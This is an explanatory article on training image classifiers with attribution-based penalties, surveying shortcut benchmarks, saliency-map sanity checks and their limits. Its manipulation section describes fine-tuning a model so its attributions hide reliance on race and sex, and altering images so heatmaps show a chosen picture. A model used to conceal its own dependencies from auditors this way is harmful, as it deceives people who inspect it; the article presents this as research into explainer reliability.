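# How faithful must an explanation be to train a model on it?

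## What does it mean to train a model on its own explanations?

Explanation-guided learning is a group of methods that train a machine-learning model by scoring its explanations as well as its answers. The explanation is usually a map of how much each part of an input mattered to a prediction. A person or a program supplies a second map, often of the parts that ought not to matter, and training penalises the model where the two overlap. Researchers also call the approach machine learning from explanations or explanatory interactive learning. Its usual purpose is to stop a model from relying on a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model.

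Skin-cancer classifiers are a well-studied case of shortcut learning. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) maintains a large public archive of skin-lesion photographs, many of which contain elliptical coloured patches used for colour calibration. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports patches in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and none of the malignant ones. A network can therefore score well on these images by treating a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign, but it may then misclassify a melanoma photographed next to a patch.

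In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used explanations both to detect this problem and to train against it. Heatmaps of an ordinary network's predictions highlighted the patches, which exposed the shortcut. They then located the patches automatically, as image segments whose colour was far from that of skin, and trained the network with a penalty on the importance of those segments. On test images without patches, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 0.56 to 0.61. The gain is modest, and simply leaving the patched images out of training raised the score to 0.59.

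The evidence that these classifiers rely on patches doesn't depend on heatmaps. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into images of malignant lesions, their classifier misdiagnosed significantly more of them as benign. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a smaller network on the same kind of data, and it recognised 96.5% of benign lesions in images with a patch but only 55.9% in images without one. They suspect that the patched images are easier to classify anyway, which may explain some of the gap.

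### Attributions, masks and two kinds of quality

An explainer is a method that scores how much each part of an input mattered to a model's prediction. The set of scores for one prediction is an attribution, also called a saliency map when the input is an image. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formally define an explainer as taking a model f and an input x with d features and returning d numbers, one for each feature's contribution to f(x). They also point out that infinitely many attributions fit, because there are d unknown scores and only one prediction to account for, so each explainer needs extra assumptions to determine one.

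A mask is an annotation that marks which features of an example are irrelevant (or relevant) to its label. In the skin-cancer case, it covers the patch. Masks can be wrong. When Nauta and colleagues reused the masks that Rieger's team had published, they found that some did not cover the whole patch and had to enlarge them.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the prediction depends on, while plausibility is how well it agrees with what a person considers good reasons. An explanation can easily have one without the other. If a network classifies a skin lesion using a calibration chart in the photo, a heatmap that highlights the chart is faithful but implausible. A dermatologist would probably prefer a heatmap that highlights the lesion, which would be plausible but unfaithful.

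### The common explainers

The input gradient is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. A large value at a pixel means a tiny change to that pixel would affect the output a lot. The gradient takes little compute to calculate, but it can be close to zero when the model is very confident, even for features that made it confident.

Integrated gradients is designed to avoid this by accumulating gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the real input. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends, and they depend on the choice of baseline.

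Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each channel is a coarse grid showing where some pattern occurs. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, sums the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The resulting grid is smaller than the image, so enlarging it produces a blurry map.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) computes an attribution without derivatives. It makes many altered copies of an input, such as an image with chunks hidden, and fits a simple linear model to the original model's predictions on them. The linear model's weights are the attribution.

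Occlusion, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced for image networks in 2014, is a still simpler method. It covers part of the image with a grey box, records how far the predicted probability changes, and repeats this for other parts. Nauta and colleagues note that the network was not trained on images with grey boxes. Its output may therefore change as much because the altered picture is unfamiliar as because of what the box hides.

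These methods often disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to each method's assumptions about baselines, paths and neighbourhoods, and conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions.

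### One training step

Most explanation-guided methods minimise a sum of two terms:

total loss = L_task( f(x), y ) + λ · L_exp( E(f, x), m )

Here x is an input, y its correct label, f the model, E the explainer and m the mask. L_task is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. L_exp is the explanation loss, a penalty for mismatch between the attribution and the mask, and λ is its weight.

In each training step, the model first predicts a label for each example in a small batch, as usual. The explainer then computes an attribution for each prediction. The explanation loss compares the attribution with the mask, typically by multiplying them position by position to keep only the scores in the irrelevant region, then adding up the squares of those scores. Finally, the optimiser calculates how the total loss changes with each of the model's weights and adjusts them all slightly to lower it.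 Examples without a mask contribute only the label loss, so a training set can be partly annotated.

In a linear model with output w₁ × lesion + w₂ × patch, the input gradient is (w₁, w₂), and with a mask of (0, 1) the explanation loss is w₂². Its derivative with respect to w₂ is 2w₂, so at each step the explanation loss pushes w₂ towards zero in proportion to λ, while only the task loss affects w₁. Because w₂ fully determines how this model depends on the patch, the attribution cannot misstate that dependence. In a deep network it can, because the gradient at a training image describes the model only very close to that image. Heo and colleagues show that a network can have zero gradient with respect to the irrelevant feature at every training point and still respond to that feature elsewhere.

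The explainer must also work with gradient descent, which can act on an explanation loss only if the attribution changes smoothly with the weights. It must be fast too, because training computes explanations for the whole training set many times. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) timed LIME at 1.54 seconds for one small image on a laptop and the input gradient at 0.000045 seconds.

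λ is hard to choose because the usual method favors models that use the shortcut. That method is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-back validation data, which normally contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross recommends raising λ until the explanation and task terms of the loss are roughly equal in size. Far above that, the explanation term dominates and the model does no better than guessing.

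### Right for the right reasons

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gave the approach its present form and its slogan. Researchers had already trained text classifiers on passages that annotators had highlighted as evidence, and Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun had shown in 1992 that penalising input gradients everywhere can help a network generalise. The 2017 paper combined these ideas by penalising input gradients only where a mask marks a feature as irrelevant.

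Ross and colleagues developed their method because explanation tools such as LIME "cannot correct the problems they reveal". One of their examples is a model meant to prioritise care for pneumonia patients, which had learned to associate asthma with lower risk. The pattern was real in the hospital's records, because patients with asthma received better care, but acting on it would have been dangerous. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant features and not to enlarge them on relevant ones, reasoning that nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

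One small experiment used 5-by-5-pixel images in two classes that a network could tell apart by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. With masks over the corners on about 1,000 images, some 5% of the data, it switched to the top-row rule, and at intermediate settings it used a mixture. However, the evidence for this gradual transition was the input gradient, which is the same quantity that training penalized. A more independent check would require test data on which the corner rule fails.

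### Decoy-MNIST and its variants

Ross and colleagues built such a test, Decoy-MNIST, from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They added a 4-by-4 grey square to a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images, the square's brightness is 255 − 25y for digit y, so a 0 comes with a white square and a 9 with a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade is random. Their network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST. When trained on Decoy-MNIST, it reached 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. Penalizing the network for relying on the squares restored its test accuracy to the ordinary MNIST level.

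The benchmark became popular because the experimenter knows exactly what the shortcut is and where to put the mask. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that it is also easy, since the decoy always sits in a corner and never overlaps with the digit. Papers also build the benchmark differently, which is a bigger problem for anyone reading the literature. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version with squares in all four corners, on which accuracy falls from 98.7% to 72.5%. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) and *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) keep the decoy in a corner, but the scores of their uncorrected networks differ by about 15 points. Heo and colleagues place a separate decoy panel beside the digit, swap the two positions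 at random, and set the decoy in test images to match some other digit.

| Source | Decoy | Uncorrected model | With a penalty on input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heo and colleagues | Panel beside the digit | 15.1% | 72.5% |
| Ross and colleagues | Square in a corner | 55% | About 96% |
| Rieger and colleagues | Patch in a corner | 60.1% | 99.0% |
| Ghitu and colleagues | Patch in a corner | 63.9% | 92.2% |
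| Friedrich and colleagues | Square in a corner | 78.9% | 98.8% |

The networks also differ, from a small perceptron in the original to a convolutional network in Rieger's experiments. So the same kind of penalty appears to fix the problem completely in one paper and only partly in another. Results for the method that Rieger and colleagues proposed vary even more. It scores 97.2% on their own version of Decoy-MNIST and 14.5% on Heo's, slightly below the score with no correction. Heo and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the different set-up. Decoy-MNIST scores are meaningful only when compared with others from the same paper.

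Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on a subgroup. Ghitu's uncorrected network had a worst-group accuracy of only 22.4%, which is its accuracy on the subgroup of test examples where it did worst.

### A diagnosis and a training signal

The argument in the 2017 paper is that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, forcing them to match what experts know should make the behaviour match too. Rieger and colleagues likewise assume "a truthful explanation method", and Friedrich and colleagues assume that explainers are correct but call this an open question. Ghitu and colleagues think the assumption often fails. Input gradients can change drastically when the input changes imperceptibly, which they think makes these gradients a poor thing to optimise.

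Someone who reads a heatmap to decide whether a classifier is safe needs it to describe that classifier accurately. When explanations are used for training, lowering the explanation loss has to make the model rely less on the masked features. An explainer could be too noisy for judging safety and still adequate for training, if its errors average out over thousands of examples.

Friedrich's experiments hint at this. One Grad-CAM heatmap of an uncorrected Decoy-MNIST network shows nothing at the decoy, although the decoy had lowered the network's accuracy by about 20 points. Anyone relying on that heatmap would have judged the model sound. Yet a penalty based on Grad-CAM raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 97.4%. The penalty could act on the decoy because, across the whole dataset, Grad-CAM did register substantial activation in that region.

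Training can also fail in the opposite way. It changes the model in whatever way lowers the loss, and an explanation loss can fall because the explanation changes while the behaviour stays the same. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested several objectives on images with artificial shortcuts. Those that act directly on attributions improved agreement with the masks by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. An explainer that is accurate for an ordinary network may therefore become inaccurate once its output is part of the loss, and testing it on the ordinary network would not reveal this.

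## What do the randomization and manipulation tests show?

Researchers usually don't know the correct attribution for a prediction, so they test explainers indirectly. A parameter-randomization test replaces a model's learned weights with random ones and checks that the attribution changes. A manipulation test checks for the opposite problem by trying to change the attribution greatly while keeping the model's predictions nearly the same.

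### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the randomization test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, partly to warn against judging explainers by eye. An edge detector finds sharp transitions in an image without using a model, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. Someone judging by appearance could easily accept such a map as an explanation of the model.

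The experimenter computes the attribution for a trained network and an image, replaces some of the network's weights with random numbers, computes the attribution again, and measures how similar the two attributions are. In the cascading version, the experimenter randomizes the layers in order, starting at the output, until no learned weights remain. In the layer-by-layer version, the experimenter randomizes a single layer and leaves the rest as trained, which shows whether the attribution depends on that layer. Adebayo and colleagues applied the test to small networks and to Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They randomized Inception v3 in 17 stages.

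They measured the similarity between maps in several ways. Spearman rank correlation compares how two maps order the pixels by importance. They calculated it with signed scores and with absolute values, which ignore whether a pixel counted for or against the predicted class. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch and is meant to track how alike they look. They also correlated histograms of gradients, which summarise the edges in each map.

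Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, producing almost the same picture from the trained network and from a random one. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that gives cleaner pictures by setting negative values to zero whenever the signal passes back through a ReLU, the common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map to sharpen it. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Weili Nie and others, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

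Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several stages of randomization, and both SSIM and the correlation of absolute values reflected this similarity to the original map. But the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so the map no longer distinguished evidence for the class from evidence against it.

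A linear model f(x) = w·x shows how this can happen. Its input gradient is w, so random weights produce a random map. With a baseline of zero, its integrated-gradients attribution at each position is the weight times the input value, and randomizing the weights doesn't change the input. The black background of an MNIST image has a value of zero, so the attribution there is also zero, and the digit's shape remains visible even with random weights.

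The architecture can produce outlines too. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3-by-3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient shows edges even when the filter is untrained.

### Randomizing the labels

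In the same paper, Adebayo and colleagues ran a label-randomization test. They shuffled the training labels of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, and trained networks until each had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They then compared these networks' attributions on test images with those of networks trained on the true labels. A network trained on shuffled labels does no better than chance on new images, because it has learned no general connection between an image and its label. If an attribution looks the same for both networks, it cannot be describing the connection learned from the true labels.

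Input gradients changed substantially, and so did SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over many noisy copies of the input. Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the prediction. Integrated gradients changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained easy to see.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend rejecting an explainer when it ignores something the task depends on. For example, debugging a model requires an explainer that responds to the model's weights. They describe their paper as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

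### The result depends on the task

The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a good attribution for a trained network highlights it, and an attribution for a random network may do so too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the two maps can therefore agree even when the explainer is working properly. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the experimenter uses to compare the maps.

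They designed tasks for which a trained network and a random one should give different maps. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. They also paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and based the label on only one of the two.

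Guided backpropagation passed on all of these tasks. Its maps differed visibly between trained and random networks, and when an image contained two objects, it highlighted the one the network needed. The experimenters judged example maps by eye, but they did know which object that was. The results show that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, but not that it describes the model well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test may be too easy to help people choose between explainers.

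The results of randomization tests also depend on the type of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. On Inception, an image model, leaving it out roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomization. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, the typical similarity fell close to zero with or without the multiplication.

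Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute the difference to how language models represent words. The models turn each word into a long list of numbers with no visual structure, and positive and negative scores can cancel when they are added up across that list. The same explainer can therefore appear to fail the tests on photographs but pass them on sentences.

The network's design can have a similar effect. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four explainers on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored the maps on visual criteria, with higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, where guided backpropagation would set gradients to zero, so the method behaves like the ordinary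 input gradient. The scores are subjective and come from only 15 detections, but this reason for the difference follows from how the method works.

### Noise and leftover structure

Even on a suitable task, an explainer whose maps change more after randomization is not necessarily better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, compared the randomization test with an occlusion check. They replaced each map's 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell, averaging over 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

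Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this check than input gradients and integrated gradients, although it does worse under randomization. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also did better. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs according to their contributions. Several of the paper's authors helped invent LRP. The paper acknowledges the usual weakness of occlusion, that the altered images are unfamiliar to the network.

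One reason for the conflict lies in SSIM, which includes this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance of maps A and B within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two maps of independent noise have an expected covariance of zero, which makes the factor very small. The test treats low similarity as success, so an explainer that ignored the network and returned random numbers would score extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are also noisy, so part of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

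The other reason is that randomizing from the top layer down leaves much of the network working. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it, whether the upper layers are trained or random. A faithful attribution should therefore stay near zero there as the upper layers are randomized.

Regions that activated the lower layers strongly also usually remain important after randomization. Suppose a layer has two equally large groups of activations, one ten times as strong as the other, and random weights combine them. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time, according to a formula that Binder and colleagues derive.

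Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of such a network, ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The network's behaviour had changed only partly, so a faithful attribution map should have too. Binder and colleagues accept that attributions should depend on the weights, but they recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check, not as a way to rank explainers that pass it.

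### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the procedure. Their Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test) averages attributions over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomizes from the bottom layer up. With less noise in the maps, gradient-based explainers scored worse, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap between explainers narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounts for some of the difference between explainers, but not most of it.

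Efficient MPRT does not compare two maps directly. It measures how complex the attribution is before and after the experimenter randomizes the whole network:

score = (complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity here is the entropy of a histogram of the attribution scores, which rises as the scores spread more evenly over their range. The reasoning is that a random network's output carries less information, so its attributions should be less orderly. On this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above input gradients and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

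Hedström and colleagues found that every explainer they tested changed at least somewhat under randomization, so all of them passed the yes-or-no version of the test. But all scored poorly in absolute terms, and none was consistently best. In some settings, a random attribution ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, LRP or SmoothGrad.

They also measured the tests' reliability by checking whether scores and rankings stayed stable under minor disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and Efficient MPRT between 0.55 and 0.74. The revisions improve the test, but not enough to make fine-grained rankings trustworthy. An attribution that barely changes when the weights change is still a warning sign, provided that the network's behaviour has also changed and the task allows the attribution to differ.

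### Changing the input

A manipulation test leaves the model's predictions almost intact, unlike randomization, which damages the model. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made attributions match whatever picture they chose by altering images so slightly that people would hardly notice. One of the resulting maps spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

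Their method starts from an image x and adjusts its pixels by gradient descent to minimise:

‖E(f, x′) − t‖² + γ · ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here x′ is the altered image, E(f, x′) is its attribution and t is the target map. The first term moves the attribution towards the target, the second keeps the network's output constant, and γ sets the balance. Because a ReLU has no useful second derivative, Dombrowski and colleagues ran the optimisation on a smoothed copy of the network, then tested the altered image on the original network.

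The attack worked on all six explainers tested, including input gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP. The test used 100 images for each explainer. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the vector of class probabilities was about 0.001. Results were similar on three other network architectures.

Dombrowski and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The input gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the network's output is constant, just as the steepest direction on a hill is perpendicular to the contour line. Where the surface curves sharply, a small step along it leaves the output unchanged but turns the gradient a long way. They proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the surface's maximum curvature times the distance moved along it.

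This result also suggests a remedy that leaves the model itself unchanged. ReLUs create sharp kinks in the surface, and replacing them with a smoother function when computing the attribution reduces the surface's curvature. This largely restored the original maps, and direct attacks on the smoothed explainers were much less successful. SmoothGrad, which also leaves the model unchanged, gave similar protection but needs 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

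### Changing the weights

An attacker can also leave the images alone and retrain the model. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. The developer fine-tunes the model so that its attributions hide this bias, rather than removing it. When they tried this on census data, the new attributions concealed both features and accuracy stayed essentially the same.

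The fine-tuning objective has the same two-part form as the loss in explanation-guided training:

total loss = L_task( f(x), y ) + λ · L_fool( E(f, x) )

The difference is L_fool, which rewards misleading attributions. In location fooling, L_fool is the average squared difference between the attribution and a fixed pattern, such as the frame of the image. In top-k fooling, it is the total importance of the pixels that the original model's map ranked highest.

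Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers and measured success on 10,000 validation images, counting an attribution as fooled when it came within a threshold that they had set. These are their results for Grad-CAM:

| Network | Original accuracy | Location fooling: success | Accuracy afterwards | Top-k fooling: success | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 89.2% | 71.5% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
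| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 97.3% | 74.2% | 99.9% | 74.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 81.8% | 73.7% | 98.3% | 73.1% |

This accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points across the ImageNet models that they fine-tuned against Grad-CAM or LRP. The fooling also worked on images that were not used in the fine-tuning, whereas Dombrowski's attack has to be run separately for each image.

A harder goal was to swap the attributions for two classes, so that the map for "African elephant" highlighted a fire engine in the same picture. Against LRP, the swap succeeded on about 95% of test images with VGG19 and about a third with ResNet50, but on none with DenseNet121.

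The fine-tuning might have changed what the models relied on, in which case the new maps would be accurate. To check this, Heo, Joo and Moon disturbed parts of each image in order of importance and recorded how quickly the prediction deteriorated. Using the order from the original model's map, they found that the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models deteriorated almost identically. When they used the fine-tuned model's own map instead, disturbing the parts it ranked highest did less damage than disturbing parts at random. The model apparently still relied on the same regions, and its map had become misleading. They report this check for only one case, DenseNet121 after top-k fooling against Grad-CAM.

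Fooling one explainer sometimes fooled others. Training a model to move the centre of its LRP map also fooled Grad-CAM on 50% to 67% of images, but location fooling against Grad-CAM fooled LRP on fewer than 6%. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate, and doing so convincingly reduced top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the model's five best guesses) by about 10%.

A theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) helps explain why such fine-tuning is possible. Real images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A function's values on that surface don't determine its derivatives perpendicular to the surface, so training can set those derivatives freely.

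Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value in real images. The functions x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ then give identical predictions on those images, but their input gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2). An attacker could choose the function whose gradient looks least suspicious.

Explainers that need no derivatives are vulnerable too. Attackers have fooled LIME and SHAP, a related method based on game theory, using models that behave differently on the artificial inputs these explainers generate than on real ones.

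### Is the explainer or the network at fault?

When an attribution changes after a small change to the input, the network's behaviour may have changed too. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that many robustness measures therefore count weaknesses of the network as faults of the explainer. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. At 0.06 it misclassified 85%, although the copies still resembled the original. An attribution that stayed constant across those copies would not reflect the change in the network's behaviour.

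One proposed measure is the average distance between attributions, compared only for inputs that are close together and receive similar scores for the predicted class. A separate neural network, trained for each image, generates these inputs. The tests covered digits, small photographs and chest X-rays, with an accurate and an inaccurate classifier for each.

An existing sensitivity measure ranked explainers differently depending on the classifier. For the small photographs, it ranked integrated gradients last with the accurate classifier and fourth with the inaccurate one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both classifiers, as Kiourti and colleagues wanted, though a stable ranking can still be wrong.

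Their criticism applies less to Dombrowski's experiment, which held the output almost constant. Even there, the input gradient is the network's correct slope at the altered image. The network's curvature makes that slope a poor guide to the surrounding region.

SmoothGrad was the second most robust explainer on the new measure but had the lowest fidelity, meaning its scores corresponded least well to the effect of removing features. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a general trade-off between robustness and fidelity.

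### Three distinct failures

The tests reveal three different ways in which an explainer can fail:

| Failure | What the experimenter changes | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity to weights | Replaces learned weights with random ones | The attribution stays nearly the same | Guided backpropagation in the 2018 test |
| Fragility to small input changes | Alters the image imperceptibly while holding the output steady | The attribution changes drastically | All six explainers that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked |
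| Fragility to weight changes | Fine-tunes the model while preserving most of its accuracy | The attribution changes drastically | Grad-CAM and LRP |

Passing one test gives little assurance of passing the others. Input gradients change when the weights are randomized, but an imperceptible change to the image can also alter them substantially. Grad-CAM also passed the randomization test, yet fine-tuning fooled it on more than 80% of images in each of the three networks. Of these failures, the one caused by fine-tuning is closest to what could go wrong in explanation-guided training, where the optimiser also adjusts the weights to change an attribution.

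## Does failing those tests rule out a method as a training signal?

Failing a test does not in itself disqualify an explainer. An explanation loss acts on a model only through its derivative with respect to the weights, and none of the three tests measures that derivative. For the squared penalty on masked scores, the derivative with respect to a weight w is

2 Σⱼ mⱼ · Eⱼ · ∂Eⱼ/∂w

Here Eⱼ is the attribution at position j, and mⱼ is 1 if the mask marks that position as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty can change w only if the attribution at some masked position is nonzero and changes when w changes slightly. Even then, the change in w may not reduce the model's reliance on the masked feature.

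### Insensitivity to the weights

An edge detector is the extreme case because its output does not depend on the weights. ∂Eⱼ/∂w is therefore zero everywhere, and the penalty only adds a constant to the loss. However large λ is, training proceeds as it would without the penalty. The same is true of an attribution made of random numbers, even though it scores high on the randomization test.

In the randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues rescaled each map to lie between −1 and 1, then compared only how the maps looked. Suppose an explainer always returns a(w) · s(x), where s(x) is a fixed picture of the image's edges and a(w) is a positive number that depends on the weights. After rescaling, the map is the same for every set of weights, so the explainer fails the test completely. A penalty on the unscaled map still has a nonzero derivative, because a(w) depends on the weights. But this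 is a poor training signal, because training can lower the penalty only by shrinking a(w), which shrinks the scores for the lesion and the calibration patch together. If the penalty uses the rescaled map, its derivative is zero.

Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) come close to this. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) analyses the z⁺ rule, which passes only positive contributions back through the network. Each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and the product of many such matrices tends towards a matrix that gives the same pattern whatever scores it multiplies.

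This can happen within a few layers. Suppose each layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% and 60%. After one layer, the share reaching the first unit differs by 30 percentage points depending on which unit the relevance started in. After two layers the difference is 9 points, and after five it is about 0.24. The top of the network then affects the overall scale of the pattern but almost nothing else about it.

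Sixt and colleagues found this convergence in real networks. On the image network VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph were almost identical. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, was the only modified backpropagation method they tested that avoided the problem.

A penalty on a z⁺ map could still train the lower layers, whose weights determine the common pattern. It might weaken an early detector of calibration patches, but it would do little to train the last layer to ignore that detector.

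Guided backpropagation has a different gap, because it misses hidden units that lower the score. Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σₖ vₖ · ReLU(uₖ · x), where uₖ holds the input weights of hidden unit k and vₖ is its output weight. The input gradient is the sum of vₖuₖ over the active units. Guided backpropagation drops the units with negative vₖ from this sum. A penalty on the result would therefore reduce the patch's weight only in units that raise the score. If a hidden unit detects the patch and lowers the score for "malignant", the "malignant" map omits its contribution, and the penalty doesn't change that unit.

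The explainer does depend on the weights in this example, which is consistent with Yona and Greenfeld's finding that it passes the randomization test on other tasks. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) also argues that such methods are not inherently insensitive to the top layers. Removing most of the weights in those layers, instead of randomizing them, took away much of the maps' content. Neither experiment measures the effect of the small, directed changes that gradient descent makes, but both are evidence against treating guided backpropagation as an edge detector.

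### Fragility to small input changes

Unlike Dombrowski's attack, ordinary training does not search for misleading images. But the sharp curvature that made the attack possible is still a concern, because the slope at a training image may describe the network poorly even a short distance away.

Some of this variation behaves like noise, but a squared penalty still counts it. If a masked pixel's gradient has mean s and variance v across the training images, the average penalty is s² + v, so training pushes both the mean and the variance toward zero. This is usually desirable, because a gradient that varies erratically also shows that the model depends on the pixel.

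A slope of zero is more troublesome. Let t be a feature that is either 0 or 1, such as the absence or presence of a patch, and suppose it enters the model as

f(t) = w(3t² − 2t³)

With w = 1, switching t from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1. The input gradient is 6wt(1 − t), which is zero at both values of t and peaks at 1.5 halfway between them, where there are no data. A penalty on the gradient is therefore zero for every w, and so is its derivative with respect to w. This means the penalty does not limit how heavily the model relies on the feature.

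The input gradient here violates an axiom that Sarpong and Commey call sensitivity, which requires a nonzero score for any feature that changes the prediction. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients avoid this problem. Leave-one-out compares the output with and without the feature, which gives w. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes between a baseline of t = 0 and the input, which also gives w when the feature is present. Penalising the square of either score pushes w towards zero. The integrated-gradients penalty acts only on examples where t = 1, because at t = 0 the input equals the baseline, so the score is zero.

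If the noise SmoothGrad adds to t has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average gradient is −0.06w at both values. This is a very poor explanation, because it has the wrong sign and is about a seventeenth of the right size. But the squared penalty is 0.0036w², which is zero only when w is zero, so it would still remove the feature. It would push w toward zero about 280 times more weakly than a penalty of w².

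Ordinary training may not often produce such a convenient curve, but the task loss doesn't prevent it, because that loss depends only on the outputs at t = 0 and t = 1.

### Fragility to weight changes

The fooling objective has the same form as a corrective loss, and in the census example the two are identical. Heo, Joo and Moon hid the model's bias by setting the target attribution for race and sex to zero. A developer trying to remove the bias could mask the same two features and minimise the same penalty.

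A successful manipulation therefore proves only that some weights satisfy the penalty without changing the model's behaviour. There are reasons to think ordinary corrective training may not find them.

One difference is which features are penalised. Top-k fooling penalises the pixels that mattered most to the original model, which often belong to the object itself. A model that stopped using them would lose accuracy, so the task loss favours a solution that changes only the map. A corrective mask covers features that the model should not need. On Decoy-MNIST, the digit predicts the label well enough that the model loses little accuracy when it stops using the grey square.

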